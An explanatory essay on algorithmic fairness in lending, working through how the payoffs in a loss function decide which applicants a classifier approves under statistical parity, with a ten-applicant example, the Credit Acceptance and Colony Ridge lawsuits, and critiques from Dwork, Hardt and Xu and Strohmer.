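# How a loss function that rewards correct approvals can undermine group fairness constraints such as statistical parity

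## Loan decisions, losses and statistical parity

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. A lender can use one to approve or reject loan applications, based on an estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying. The builder has to specify what counts as a good result by choosing a loss function, which assigns a number to each possible result. The classifier should make this number as small as possible. Some builders maximise a utility instead, such as profit, which is equivalent because a utility is a loss with the sign changed.

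A group fairness constraint adds the requirement that some statistic be the same for two groups, such as men and women. The best known is statistical parity, which requires that the same share of applicants in each group get a loan. Psychologists who studied educational tests worked with similar rules in the 1960s and 1970s, decades before machine learning researchers did. Under such a constraint, the lender looks for the classifier with the smallest loss among those that satisfy it.

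Statistical parity fixes how many members of each group get loans, but not which members. That choice depends on the loss function. If the loss function leaves out something relevant, the result can be loans to people who will default while creditworthy members of the same group are rejected.

### Payoffs and the approval threshold

The lender can approve or deny a loan, and the applicant would either repay or default, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a payoff to the lender, written as u with two subscripts. The numbers in brackets are from the worked example below.

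| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | Correct approval: u₁₁ (1) | Wrong approval: u₁₂ (−1) |
| **Reject** | Wrong rejection: u₂₁ (0) | Correct rejection: u₂₂ (0) |

When repayment is the positive outcome, a correct approval is a true positive and a wrong approval is a false positive. Models that predict default often treat default as the positive outcome, which makes a correct approval a true negative and a wrong approval a false negative. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) similarly uses label 1 for the bad outcome. Below, label 1 means that the applicant repays and decision 1 means that the lender approves.

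At the moment of decision the lender does not know which column of the table an applicant belongs in. It has only a repayment probability, p. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, work out what a rational lender does with it. Approving the applicant is worth, on average,

u₁₁p + u₁₂(1 − p),

and rejecting the same applicant is worth

u₂₁p + u₂₂(1 − p).

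Subtract the second from the first and collect terms. The gain from approving rather than rejecting is

αp + β(1 − p), where α = u₁₁ − u₂₁ and β = u₁₂ − u₂₂.

α is the lender's gain from approving someone who would repay, and β is its gain from approving someone who would default. For an ordinary lender, α is positive and β is negative.

The same expression can be written β + (α − β)p. As long as α exceeds β, this rises with p, so likelier repayers are always worth more to the lender. It crosses zero at a single point, and the best rule without any constraint is to approve an applicant if

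p > −β/(α − β).

This assumes the lender can fund everyone who meets the threshold. If it can't, it lends to the highest-ranked applicants first and stops when the money runs out.

The decision depends only on α and β, which can be the same for losses that look different. A classifier that counts mistakes has a loss of 1 for each wrong approval or wrong rejection and 0 otherwise. Written as payoffs, this loss gives 0 and −1 in the top row of the table and −1 and 0 in the bottom row, so α = 1 and β = −1. A lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan, loses 1 on a default and gets nothing from a rejection has the same α and β, so it makes the same decisions as the classifier, with a threshold of 1/2.

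Gains and losses on real loans are less symmetrical. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) models a simplified bank that earns interest at rate z on a loan of size s and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. Its expected profit is pzs − (1 − p)s. Here α = zs and β = −s, so the loan size cancels and the threshold is 1/(1 + z). At 10% interest, the bank should lend only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suppose for illustration that a default costs six times what a repaid loan returns, which gives a threshold of 6/7, or about 86%. A higher default cost relative to that return raises the threshold, so fewer people get loans.

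All of this assumes that p is the true probability of repayment. In practice, somebody has to decide what "repaying" means before anyone can estimate its probability. The same chapter analyses US Federal Reserve credit data on 174,047 people. As a proxy for default, the data record whether a person fell 90 days or more behind on an account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection account. Errors from using such a proxy are a serious subject of their own, but the difficulty with parity arises even when every p is exactly right.

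### Three parity criteria

D = 1 means a loan is approved, Y = 1 means the applicant repays, and A and B are the two groups. A vertical bar means "given that" or "among".

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires that

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).

People want statistical parity because it gives each group loans in proportion to its number of applicants, and because a gap in approval rates may result from earlier unfairness. For a yes-or-no decision, the definition in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) allows the two groups' approval rates to differ by up to a small amount ε. Others require the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher, following a rule of thumb in American discrimination law.

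Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B).

The rationale for equal opportunity is that someone who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it as a replacement for statistical parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They argued in part that a perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity but violates statistical parity whenever the groups repay at different rates.

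Predictive parity, also called PPV parity after the statistic "positive predictive value", looks only at people who got loans:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B).

Requiring equal predictive values is attractive because an approval then carries the same evidence about the borrower in either group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes a family of such views, on which a score must "mean the same thing" for each group. Hinsch goes further in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) and makes equal predictive values the only formal test of whether a procedure discriminates.

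In a later chapter, *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan try to match the statistical criteria to moral principles and find only loose connections. Statistical parity is closest to the broad ideal that people of equal ability and ambition should do equally well in life, but that ideal concerns whole lives rather than single decisions such as a loan. The usual objection to equal outcomes is that they ignore differences in merit between individuals. This objection is somewhat weaker against statistical parity, because one can accept those differences and still hold that they average out across large groups.

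Statistical parity also has less basis in law than it can appear to. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, write that it formalises the doctrine of disparate impact, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The employer in that case required a high school diploma for promotion, a rule that shut out most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. But as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, the doctrine bars only *unjustified* disparities, so the disparity would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the work. Statistical parity has no such exception. The encyclopedia entry's more limited claim, that equal selection rates resemble the legal concept, seems about right.

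Corbett-Davies and Goel object to the whole approach. They think the lender should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. When risk is distributed differently in two groups, group-level statistics will differ even if the lender treats equally risky people identically, so a gap is poor evidence of discrimination. This is a good argument against treating every gap as proof of wrongdoing, but it does not settle whether a regulator might want equal approval rates for some other reason. They acknowledge that a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups.

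### What statistical parity leaves open

If a regulator imposes statistical parity, an inspector can check compliance knowing only the size of each group and the number of approvals in each. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues call the list of approval counts per group a *profile*, and use it to sort losses by whether they can ever fall when errors within a group rise. Statistical parity is a condition on the profile alone. Swapping an approved member of group B for a rejected one does not change the profile, however different the two people are.

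Equal opportunity and predictive parity do depend on who gets the loans, because both formulas contain Y. If the lender replaces a likely repayer with a likely defaulter, the expected repayment rate among its borrowers drops, and so does the expected share of repayers who get loans. Even so, these criteria may not always lead the lender to the applicants most likely to repay.

### Ten applicants

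For example, ten people apply for loans of the same size, five from group A and five from group B, which the regulator wants to protect. A repaid loan earns the lender 1, a default costs it 1, and a rejection earns nothing, so α = 1 and β = −1. The expected gain from approving someone with repayment probability p is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the threshold is 1/2.

| Group A: p | Gain if approved | Group B: p | Gain if approved |
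|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.4 |
| 0.30 | −0.4 | 0.10 | −0.8 |

With no constraint, the lender approves everyone whose expected gain is above zero. Four people in group A qualify, with a combined expected gain of 2.5, and two in group B, with a combined expected gain of 1.2. The total is 3.7, which is more than any other set of decisions would give.

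The result fails all three criteria. The lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, which violates statistical parity. It also violates equal opportunity. Summing the repayment probabilities gives an expected 3.55 repayers in group A, of whom 3.25 (92%) are approved, and 2.4 in group B, of whom 1.6 (67%) are approved. Predictive parity fails only narrowly, since the lender can expect 81% of its borrowers in group A to repay and 80% of those in group B.

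The lender produced these gaps by applying one threshold to ten accurate probabilities, without prejudice or bad estimates. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) states more generally that thresholding is optimal when there is no constraint, but that a single threshold generally violates group fairness criteria, and that even true probabilities do not guarantee predictive parity. Such gaps also appear in real data. When Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan apply their six-to-one cost ratio to the Federal Reserve data in *Classification*, the profit-maximising cutoffs approve good payers in the Asian group at twice the rate of good payers in the Black group.

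Changing the payoffs α and β can change who is approved, even when the applicants and their probabilities stay the same. Of the ten applicants, a lender with that six-to-one ratio, and therefore a threshold of 86%, would approve two in group A and one in group B. The bank that charges 10% interest and loses the whole loan on a default would approve only the applicant in group A with p = 0.95.

Statistical parity requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate. Because the groups are the same size, they must receive equal numbers of loans, which rules out the lender's choice of four approvals in one group and two in the other. Of the 1,024 ways to approve or reject ten people, 252 give the two groups the same number of loans. One approves the two people most likely to repay in each group. Another approves the two most likely to repay in group A and the two *least* likely in group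 B. Both satisfy statistical parity because it depends only on how many people are approved in each group.

The choice among the 252 options therefore depends on the loss, the only part of the problem besides the constraint. If group B must receive more approvals, which applicants get them, and what in the loss determines that?

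## Losses that reward correct approvals but do not charge for defaults

A loss that ignores defaults is the easiest bad loss to build. Suppose the classifier earns one point for each correct approval and nothing for any other result. Then α = 1 and β = 0, so the gain from approving an applicant, αp + β(1 − p), is p. Since p is never negative, approving an applicant never lowers the score, and the classifier approves all ten applicants.

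A regulator who checked approval rates would find nothing wrong, because the lender approves everyone in both groups and so satisfies statistical parity. Equal opportunity also holds, since everyone who would repay gets a loan. Only predictive parity fails, because the lender can expect 71% of its borrowers in group A to repay, against 48% in group B. It can therefore expect 2.6 defaults among the five loans to group B. If a default really costs the lender 1, it can expect to lose 0.2 on those five loans and to make 1.9 on all ten, compared with 3.7 on the six loans it would have chosen with the right payoffs.

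A loss with these payoffs can look reasonable. A builder who worries about turning away creditworthy people might assign a loss of 1 to each wrong rejection and 0 to every other outcome. Then u₂₁ = −1 and the other three payoffs are 0, which again gives α = 1 and β = 0. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the share of repayers who get loans, known in machine learning as recall. Recall is worth reporting, but a lender can reach 100% recall by approving every applicant.

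Credit modellers normally count both rejecting repayers and approving defaulters as mistakes. Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*, trained a model on part of a set of more than 300,000 loan applications. They treated rejected repayers as lost profit and approved defaulters as added risk, and noted that the two costs are unequal. Only 8% of the applicants in their data defaulted, so a classifier that approved everybody would be right 92% of the time. A builder who looked only at accuracy could easily miss that the loss function did not penalize approving defaulters.

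### How large the charge has to be

A charge for defaults can be too small to prevent risky approvals. With β = −0.25, the cutoff −β/(α − β) is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Only one of the ten applicants, the one in group B with p = 0.10, falls below it. The lender still approves the other nine, including people who are more than twice as likely to default as to repay.

| β (with α = 1) | Cutoff | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected defaults |
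|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.05 |
| −0.25 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 | 3.15 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 1.15 |
| −6 | 0.86 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The right charge for a default depends on the lender's cutoff, the repayment probability t below which a loan is not worth making. With α = 1, the charge has to be t/(1 − t), which is the odds of repayment at the cutoff. That is 1 for a cutoff of 50% and 9 for a cutoff of 90%. A lender with thin margins needs a high cutoff, so a charge that seems severe can still be far too small.

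Statistical parity helps little. With β = −0.25 and equal numbers of loans in each group, the lender is indifferent between making four loans per group and five. The fifth pair of applicants have p = 0.30 and p = 0.10, so their gains of 0.125 and −0.125 cancel out.

### A cap on the number of loans

A lender with a fixed number of loans to give out is in a better position, even if its loss contains no charge for defaults. If it makes n loans, its total expected gain is

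nβ + (α − β) × (the sum of p over the people approved).

The first term does not depend on who gets the loans. As long as α exceeds β, the lender maximises the second term by approving the n applicants with the highest p. With α = 1, β = 0 and a cap of six loans, it approves the top four applicants in group A and the top two in group B, the same six that a lender with β = −1 would approve without a cap. Under statistical parity and the same cap, the lender approves the top three applicants in each group, with p of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 in group A and 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40 in group B.

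The cap of six works only because six happens to be a good number. With a cap of nine, a lender with β = 0 would reject only the applicant with p = 0.10, while a lender with β = −1 would still stop at six and leave the rest of the money unlent. So a cap can replace the missing charge for defaults, but whoever sets it needs to know what a default costs.

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies this kind of problem in general, with examples such as specialist appointments, places in a programme for gifted children and research grants. A decision maker must give the resource to exactly a fixed share c of the population. It aims to maximise the number of true positives, meaning people who receive the resource and turn out to be the right recipients. The objective includes no penalty for false positives.

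At a fixed capacity, they prove, this makes no difference to who is chosen. Take any loss that charges a for each wrong approval, b for each wrong rejection and nothing for correct decisions. Let r be the share of the population that would repay and T the share that both gets a loan and repays. Wrong approvals are then c − T and wrong rejections are r − T, so the loss is

a(c − T) + b(r − T) = ac + br − (a + b)T.

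Everything except T is fixed, so maximising the number of true positives minimises the loss, unless both kinds of mistake carry zero loss. As they point out, this equivalence does not carry over to comparisons between groups that have different repayment rates or receive different amounts of the resource, so equalising true positives between such groups does not necessarily equalise their losses.

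### Max-min fairness under a cap

Their main fairness rule, which they adapt from work on dividing resources, is *max-min fairness*. Under this rule, the decision maker compares the number of true positives per member in each group and chooses the allocation that makes the lowest of these numbers as high as possible. If extra resources always help a group at least a little, and the decision maker can freely adjust the allocation within each group, all groups end up with the same number of true positives per member. When the groups also have equal base rates (here, equal shares of people who would repay), this allocation is the same as the best one under equal opportunity.

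Such a rule can favour the group about which the decision maker knows less. Bachmat and Livni Navon show this for two groups when one of them has more people at every high level of predicted probability, a condition they call *tail dominance*. The other group then gets at least as large a share of the resource per member, because each unit produces fewer true positives in that group and it needs more units to reach the same number.

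The ten applicants fit this pattern because each person in group A is at least as likely to repay as the person of the same rank in group B. Suppose there are four loans.

| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Expected repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most true positives | 3 | 1 | 3.55 |
| Statistical parity | 2 | 2 | 3.45 |
| Max-min fairness | 1.81 | 2.19 | 3.35 |

The fractions come from lotteries, which the theory permits. The second-best applicant in group A gets a loan with probability 0.81, and the third-best in group B gets one with probability 0.19. Max-min fairness moves more loans to group B than statistical parity does, although the drawback in this example is small.

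The loss of true positives can be much larger. For example, a clinic might have 100 specialist appointments and two groups of 1,000 patients, with 9% of each group having some condition. Good records in group A let the clinic identify 100 patients with a 90% chance of having it and all but rule out the rest. Group B's records are so poor that the clinic can only assign every patient the same 9% chance. If the clinic gives all the appointments to group A, it can expect to find 90 cases. Under max-min fairness, it gives about 9 appointments to group A and 91 to group B, and finds about 16 cases. Equal opportunity has the same effect because the base rates are equal. If group B's patients each had a 1% chance instead, max-min fairness would reduce the total to about two. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the loss of true positives has no general bound.

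They also offer two rules that do guarantee a minimum share of the true positives achievable without a fairness rule. *Proportional fairness* maximises the product of the groups' true positives, adjusted for group size. With two equal-sized groups and accurate probabilities, it keeps at least half of the unconstrained total. *Achievable equal opportunity* compares each group's true positives with the most it could have had with all the resources. With m groups, it keeps at least 1/m of the unconstrained total. In the clinic, both rules split the appointments 50–50 and find 49 or 50 cases.

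These results depend on assumptions that matter for lending. The predicted probabilities must be calibrated, so that about 30% of people given a 30% chance turn out positive. The theorems on two groups also assume that each group's share goes to its highest-scoring members. That assumption is harmless for max-min fairness, because swapping in a likelier member of the same group never lowers the group's count. But the objective suits appointments better than loans. A wasted appointment mostly just uses up a slot, which the capacity limit already accounts for, while a default costs the lender money and can leave the borrower without a car or a home.

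### When default pays as well as repayment, or better

So far α has been larger than β, so applicants who are more likely to repay have at least been approved first. If β equals α, the gain β + (α − β)p is the same for every applicant, regardless of their chance of repaying, and gives no basis for ranking them. A loan officer who earns a fixed commission on each loan and loses nothing if the borrower defaults has payoffs like this.

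A cap does not help here. Suppose α = β = 1 and the lender has to make three loans in each group of five applicants. There are ten ways to choose three people from each group, so there are 100 combinations, all worth exactly 6. The lender could therefore end up choosing by the order in which the applications arrived. In group B, it could choose the best three applicants and expect one default, or the worst three and expect 2.2.

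If β is larger than α, the order reverses. With α = 1 and β = 1.5, the gain from an approval is 1.5 − 0.5p, which falls as p rises. All ten gains are still positive, so a lender without a cap approves everyone, just as it does with β = 0. With only three loans per group, the lender picks the applicants with p = 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40 in group B, and those with p = 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80 in group A. It can expect 2.2 of the three borrowers in group B to default. The approval rate is 60% in both groups, so these choices satisfy statistical parity exactly as well as approving the three applicants with the highest p in each group would.

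A lender that also loses money on repaid loans would choose defaulters even without a cap. When α is negative and β is positive, approving is worthwhile only if

p < β/(β − α),

which is an upper-bound threshold: the lender approves everyone below the cutoff and nobody above it. With α = −1 and β = 1, it would approve the one applicant in group A and the three in group B who are more likely to default than to repay.

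The payoffs therefore have to meet two requirements. α has to exceed β for the order to be right, and β has to be negative enough for the cutoff to be right. How negative depends on α and on the probability at which loans stop being worthwhile. A loss with α = 1 and β = 0 gets the order right but the cutoff wrong, so a well-chosen cap corrects the problem. A cap can't correct a loss with β above α, because that loss gets the order wrong.

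Baumann and colleagues rule out the reversed order at the start of their analysis by assuming that a decision maker who knew the outcomes in advance would approve everyone who was going to repay and reject everyone who was going to default. They conclude that α must exceed β. Their assumption implies the stronger condition that α is positive and β is negative, but the weaker inequality fixes the order and also determines whether a loss can fall when errors within a group rise. The inequality must hold in each group separately, since a lender's payoffs may differ by group.

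### Lenders accused of profiting from default

For most lenders β is clearly negative. But a lender can collect payments and fees before a borrower defaults, then repossess and sell the collateral, and sue for whatever is still owed. If all of this brings in more than the loan cost, β is positive. American authorities have accused at least two companies of operating in roughly this way. The accusations concern the companies' incentives and are not evidence about a classifier's loss function.

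In January 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and New York's attorney general sued Credit Acceptance, one of the largest US companies financing cars for people with poor credit. Their announcement, quoted in Auto Remarketing's *Credit Acceptance responds to suit by CFPB & NY AG*, alleged that the company projected what it could extract from each borrower, including through repossession and wage garnishment, without considering whether the borrower could afford the loan. The company then allegedly split the projected collections with the car dealer, so that both would profit "even if the borrower ended up in delinquency, default" or lost the car. According to American Banker's *CFPB lawsuit seen as warning shot to subprime auto lenders*, the company repossessed over 25% of the cars it financed nationally and 44% of those in New York.

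The officials gave the example of a customer who signed a contract for more than $13,000, for a car that the dealer needed only $5,614 to sell. After she had paid over $7,600, the company repossessed the car, sold it at auction and sued her for more than $7,500. If the company itself spent anywhere near $5,614, it made money on this default, so β was positive. Whether β was also larger than α depends on how much the company collected from the lawsuit. If it collected everything it sued for, it received over $15,000, which may well be more than the contract would have brought in. If it collected little, it would have made more if she had paid in full.

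Credit Acceptance (2023) replied in its motion to dismiss that it buys contracts dealers have already signed with customers, rather than lending to consumers directly, and has no contact with those customers beforehand. It said that no law requires car finance companies to consider whether a buyer can afford to repay, though it does verify income and cap payments as a share of income. It added that its score estimates how much it will collect on a contract and is used to set what it pays the dealer, not to decide whether to approve an applicant.

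If that is right, the score may still affect the payoffs, even though it is not an approval classifier. When the company pays less for a risky contract, it gains more on that contract whether the borrower repays or defaults, so α and β both rise. With a large enough discount, β becomes positive and the company no longer has a financial reason to turn the borrower away. Using a single α and β for all applicants leaves out this effect, because it amounts to assuming that everyone borrows on the same terms.

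The CFPB left the case in April 2025. In September 2026 the company, which denied wrongdoing, reached a $710 million settlement with 40 states and Washington, D.C., that also resolves the New York lawsuit. The settlement was due to take effect on 2 November 2026. Claims Journal's *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026) reports that the company will forgive $634 million owed by more than 55,000 borrowers and pay $60 million in restitution and a $15.5 million penalty. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026), the states alleged that the company's own score sometimes predicted that a borrower would not repay even the principal. One term of the settlement directly changes β by requiring the company to waive 95% of the debt on certain risky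 loans that fail within 12 or 18 months and barring it from suing for the rest.

The other company, Colony Ridge, sold land north of Houston and financed the purchases itself. In December 2023 the Justice Department and the CFPB accused it of deceiving tens of thousands of Hispanic buyers into high-interest loans that many could not afford. Prosecutors said the developer then benefited when it foreclosed, according to Despart (2026) in *Trump's DOJ will move forward with Colony Ridge settlement*. Colony Ridge denies wrongdoing. It began foreclosure within three years on at least 30% of the lots it financed, according to National Mortgage News' *Developer Colony Ridge to pay $68M in DOJ, Texas settlement*. A seller that takes back a lot can sell it again, so a default may cost it little or even bring in money.

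The lawsuit alleged reverse redlining, which is the practice of targeting minority neighbourhoods with harmful loans, whereas redlining is refusing them loans. Statistical parity would be a poor safeguard against reverse redlining because the targeted group gets plenty of approvals. A regulator who looked only at approval rates might even conclude that the lender favoured the group.

In February 2026 the Justice Department agreed to a $68 million settlement with Colony Ridge. It allots $48 million to flood prevention and drainage and $20 million to law enforcement, with nothing going directly to the borrowers (Bloomberg Law, *US's $68 Million Texas Fair Lending Settlement Ripped by Judge*, 2026). The judge refused to endorse the deal, but the department went ahead anyway. He closed the case in late April, so no court oversees the settlement (Martínez, *Judge Slams $68M DOJ Deal As He Ends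 Colony Ridge Suit*, 2026). Colony Ridge has told the court that it is already carrying out the terms, including stricter lending standards.

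## Statistical parity met by approving people who will default

So far the payoffs have been the same for everyone, but a lender's payoffs and the quality of its predictions can differ between groups. The lender may then approve the same share of each group while picking borrowers who will repay in group A and borrowers who will default in group B.

Dwork and colleagues used this possibility in *Fairness Through Awareness* to argue that statistical parity is an inadequate definition of fairness. In their view, a fair classifier treats people similarly if they are similar in the respects that matter for the decision, such as creditworthiness. They give three examples of decisions that satisfy parity but are "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view.

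### Reduced utility, self-fulfilling prophecy and subset targeting

In the example called *reduced utility*, an organisation wants to recruit the most talented people. The culture of the protected group steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance. In the majority, the pattern is reversed. The organisation knows only the majority's pattern, so it looks for people who studied economics. It can recruit the same share of each group, but it gets the majority's strongest students and the protected group's weaker ones. The organisation intends no harm and is itself worse off. Its mistake comes from ignoring group membership, which some classifiers are required to do.

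A lender would make the same mistake if it ranked applicants by a feature that correlates with repayment in group A but with default in group B. It would think it was approving the best three applicants in each group, but it would approve the worst three in group B.

In a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, the decision maker deliberately chooses unqualified members of the protected group. When they do badly, it cites their record as a reason not to spend resources on the group in future. Dwork and colleagues admit that this is senseless, but statistical parity does not rule it out.

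They also describe a milder version in hiring. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones. Their only source is a private communication from Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, which is thin evidence of how common the practice is. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) describes how the employer can then interview both groups at equal rates but hire them at different rates. Someone who looks only at the interviews may think the process is fair, and the employer can later use the results to justify hiring fewer people from the protected group.

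*Subset targeting* works because parity for a group does not imply parity for smaller groups within it. For instance, a lender could give all of group B's loans to men. In Dwork and colleagues' example, an advertiser shows an advert to members of the protected group who are likely to want the product and to people outside the group who are very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the advert equally often, but a click is strong evidence that someone belongs to the protected group.

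### The best of one group and the worst of the other

Different payoffs for each group can reproduce the self-fulfilling prophecy with the ten loan applicants. For group A, the lender has the ordinary payoffs α = 1 and β = −1. It wants group B to have a bad record, so its payoffs for that group are α = −1 and β = 1. Approving someone is then worth 2p − 1 to the lender in group A and 1 − 2p in group B.

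Statistical parity requires equal numbers of loans in the two groups. For each number, the lender picks the applicants it values most.

| Loans per group | Value in A | Value in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

Three loans per group is best, so the lender approves the top three applicants in group A and the bottom three in group B. Both approval rates are 60%. Without the constraint, it would have approved four people in group A and the same three in group B, so the only effect of parity here is to deny the fourth applicant in group A a loan.

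The next table compares this choice with others that would also satisfy parity. The last column uses the real financial payoffs, which are 1 for a repaid loan and −1 for a default in either group.

| Who gets the three loans | Expected share repaying | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| A's best three | 88% | 2.3 |
| B's best three | 67% | 1.0 |
| Three from B at random | 48% | −0.12 |
| B's worst three | 27% | −1.4 |

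Choosing the worst three in group B instead of the best three raises the lender's loss by 2.4. Dwork and colleagues describe such a decision maker as willing "to cut off its nose to spite its face". Few lenders would accept that loss for long, but one that expected to be rid of group B afterwards might accept it once.

Suppose the lender then reports that 88% of its borrowers in group A repaid and only 27% of those in group B. A manager who took 27% as the repayment probability of everyone in group B would reject the whole group at a threshold of 1/2, including the applicant with p = 0.90. Later lending would not correct the error, because rejected applicants have no loans to repay and the lender would never learn that the two best applicants in group B were good risks.

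The 27% figure is accurate for the three people the lender selected for being unlikely to repay, but misleading as an estimate for group B, whose average is 48%. An inspector could discover this by asking for the scores of rejected applicants, since every rejected applicant in group B has a higher p than every approved one. However, approval rates alone would give the inspector no reason to request those scores.

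The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" usually means a belief that makes itself true, so it is slightly inaccurate here. The members of group B are as creditworthy as before, and only their record has worsened.

### Bad selection without malice

A lender can also produce a bad record through carelessness. Dwork and colleagues mention a less malicious decision maker who picks members of the protected group at random. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, call this the "laziness" of statistical parity, since a decision maker can satisfy it by selecting carefully in one group and randomly in the other. If the lender draws three names at random from group B, the applicant with p = 0.10 has the same 60% chance of a loan as the applicant with p = 0.90. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) objects to such random treatment because it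 is unfair to the individuals who lose out.

Hardt and colleagues similarly object that parity permits a lender to accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages accepted match. They point out that this can arise naturally when there is little or no training data on one group. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) likewise notes that a decision maker may do this on purpose, or may simply have a classifier that predicts better for one group than for the other.

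Payoffs can also encourage carelessness. Suppose a public fund that wants to help group B pays the lender whatever borrowers in that group fail to repay, including interest. α and β then become equal for group B, and the lender, like the loan officer on a fixed commission, has no financial reason to choose carefully among its applicants, even though it has no ill will toward them.

Outsiders can't easily tell carelessness from intent. Legal scholars use the term *masking* for hiding deliberate discrimination behind a procedure that looks neutral. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* treats masking as prejudiced people using data mining as a tool, not as prejudice in the data mining itself. A lender that satisfies parity could hide deliberate discrimination well behind its approval figures. Dwork and colleagues list another form of masking, *reverse tokenism*, in which a bank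 rejects one obviously excellent applicant from the majority so that it can point to this person whenever someone from the protected group complains.

Masking is probably the less common problem. Barocas and Selbst say in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that discrimination by algorithms is almost always unintentional, which can make its source unusually hard to identify. If they are right, a regulator should worry more about sparse data on group B than about reversed payoffs.

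### Does maximising utility solve the problem?

One reply is that these problems come from bad selection, and a lender that maximises utility has no reason to select badly. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, argue that reduced utility and self-fulfilling prophecy are both shortcomings of utility, so the best classifier that satisfies parity has to choose well in every group. For example, a university that selected only by test score under parity would admit the same top percentage of each racial group. In a later paper, *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024), they write more cautiously that utility maximisation "(partially)" fixes the two problems, and they do not claim that it fixes subset targeting.

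The method adjusts predictions so that both groups have the same distribution of predictions, while keeping the average squared change as small as possible. For two groups of equal size, each person's new prediction is the average of their original prediction and that of the person with the same rank in the other group.

| Rank in group | p in A | p in B | Adjusted score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
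| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 1/2 on the adjusted score, the lender approves the three applicants in each group who are most likely to repay, so the reply works in this case.

The adjustment achieves parity but violates the principle that Dwork and colleagues started from, which is that the treatment of two people should differ by no more than the distance between them (a *Lipschitz condition*). Each group has an applicant with p = 0.90, but the adjusted score is 0.80 for the one in group A and 0.925 for the one in group B. Xu and Strohmer prove that, under mild assumptions, their best parity solution violates this condition unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. The result holds even if the permitted difference is any fixed multiple of the distance.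 They describe a conflict between two kinds of similarity, since their method compares people by their position within their own group and the Lipschitz condition compares them by their position in the whole population.

Even as an answer to bad selection, the reply depends on two conditions. One is that the utility must value repayment in both groups. Xu and Strohmer's measure does this automatically, because it counts inaccuracy equally for everyone. The lender with reversed payoffs in group B also maximised its utility under parity, and it chose the worst three applicants. When the payoffs are wrong, better optimisation makes the selection worse, so choosing at random would have raised the expected repayment rate from 27% to 48%.

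The scores also have to be informative in both groups. Suppose the lender has ordinary payoffs everywhere but knows nothing about individuals in group B, so it gives each of them the group average of 0.48. Each loan to group B then has an expected value of −0.04. Under parity, the lender does best by making four loans per group, for a total expected value of 2.34, compared with 2.18 for three per group. It approves the top four applicants in group A and four random members of group B, with expected repayment rates of 81% and 48% respectively. Group B can still be expected to have a bad repayment record, even though the lender wants to choose well and uses all the information it has.

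Systematically wrong scores do more damage than uninformative ones. In the economics example, the organisation's measure ranks members of the protected group backwards, and an adjustment that preserves rank within each group preserves that error. The remedy is to predict talent or repayment separately for each group, which requires data on the group and permission to use that data.

Hardt and colleagues present their criterion, equal opportunity, partly as a way to encourage lenders to gather such data. If the lender approves 92% of repayers in group A and can't tell repayers from defaulters in group B, it has to approve 92% of everyone in group B to match. The lender bears the cost of those extra defaults and can reduce it by predicting repayment better. The incentive is weak if defaults cost the lender little, as in the public fund example.

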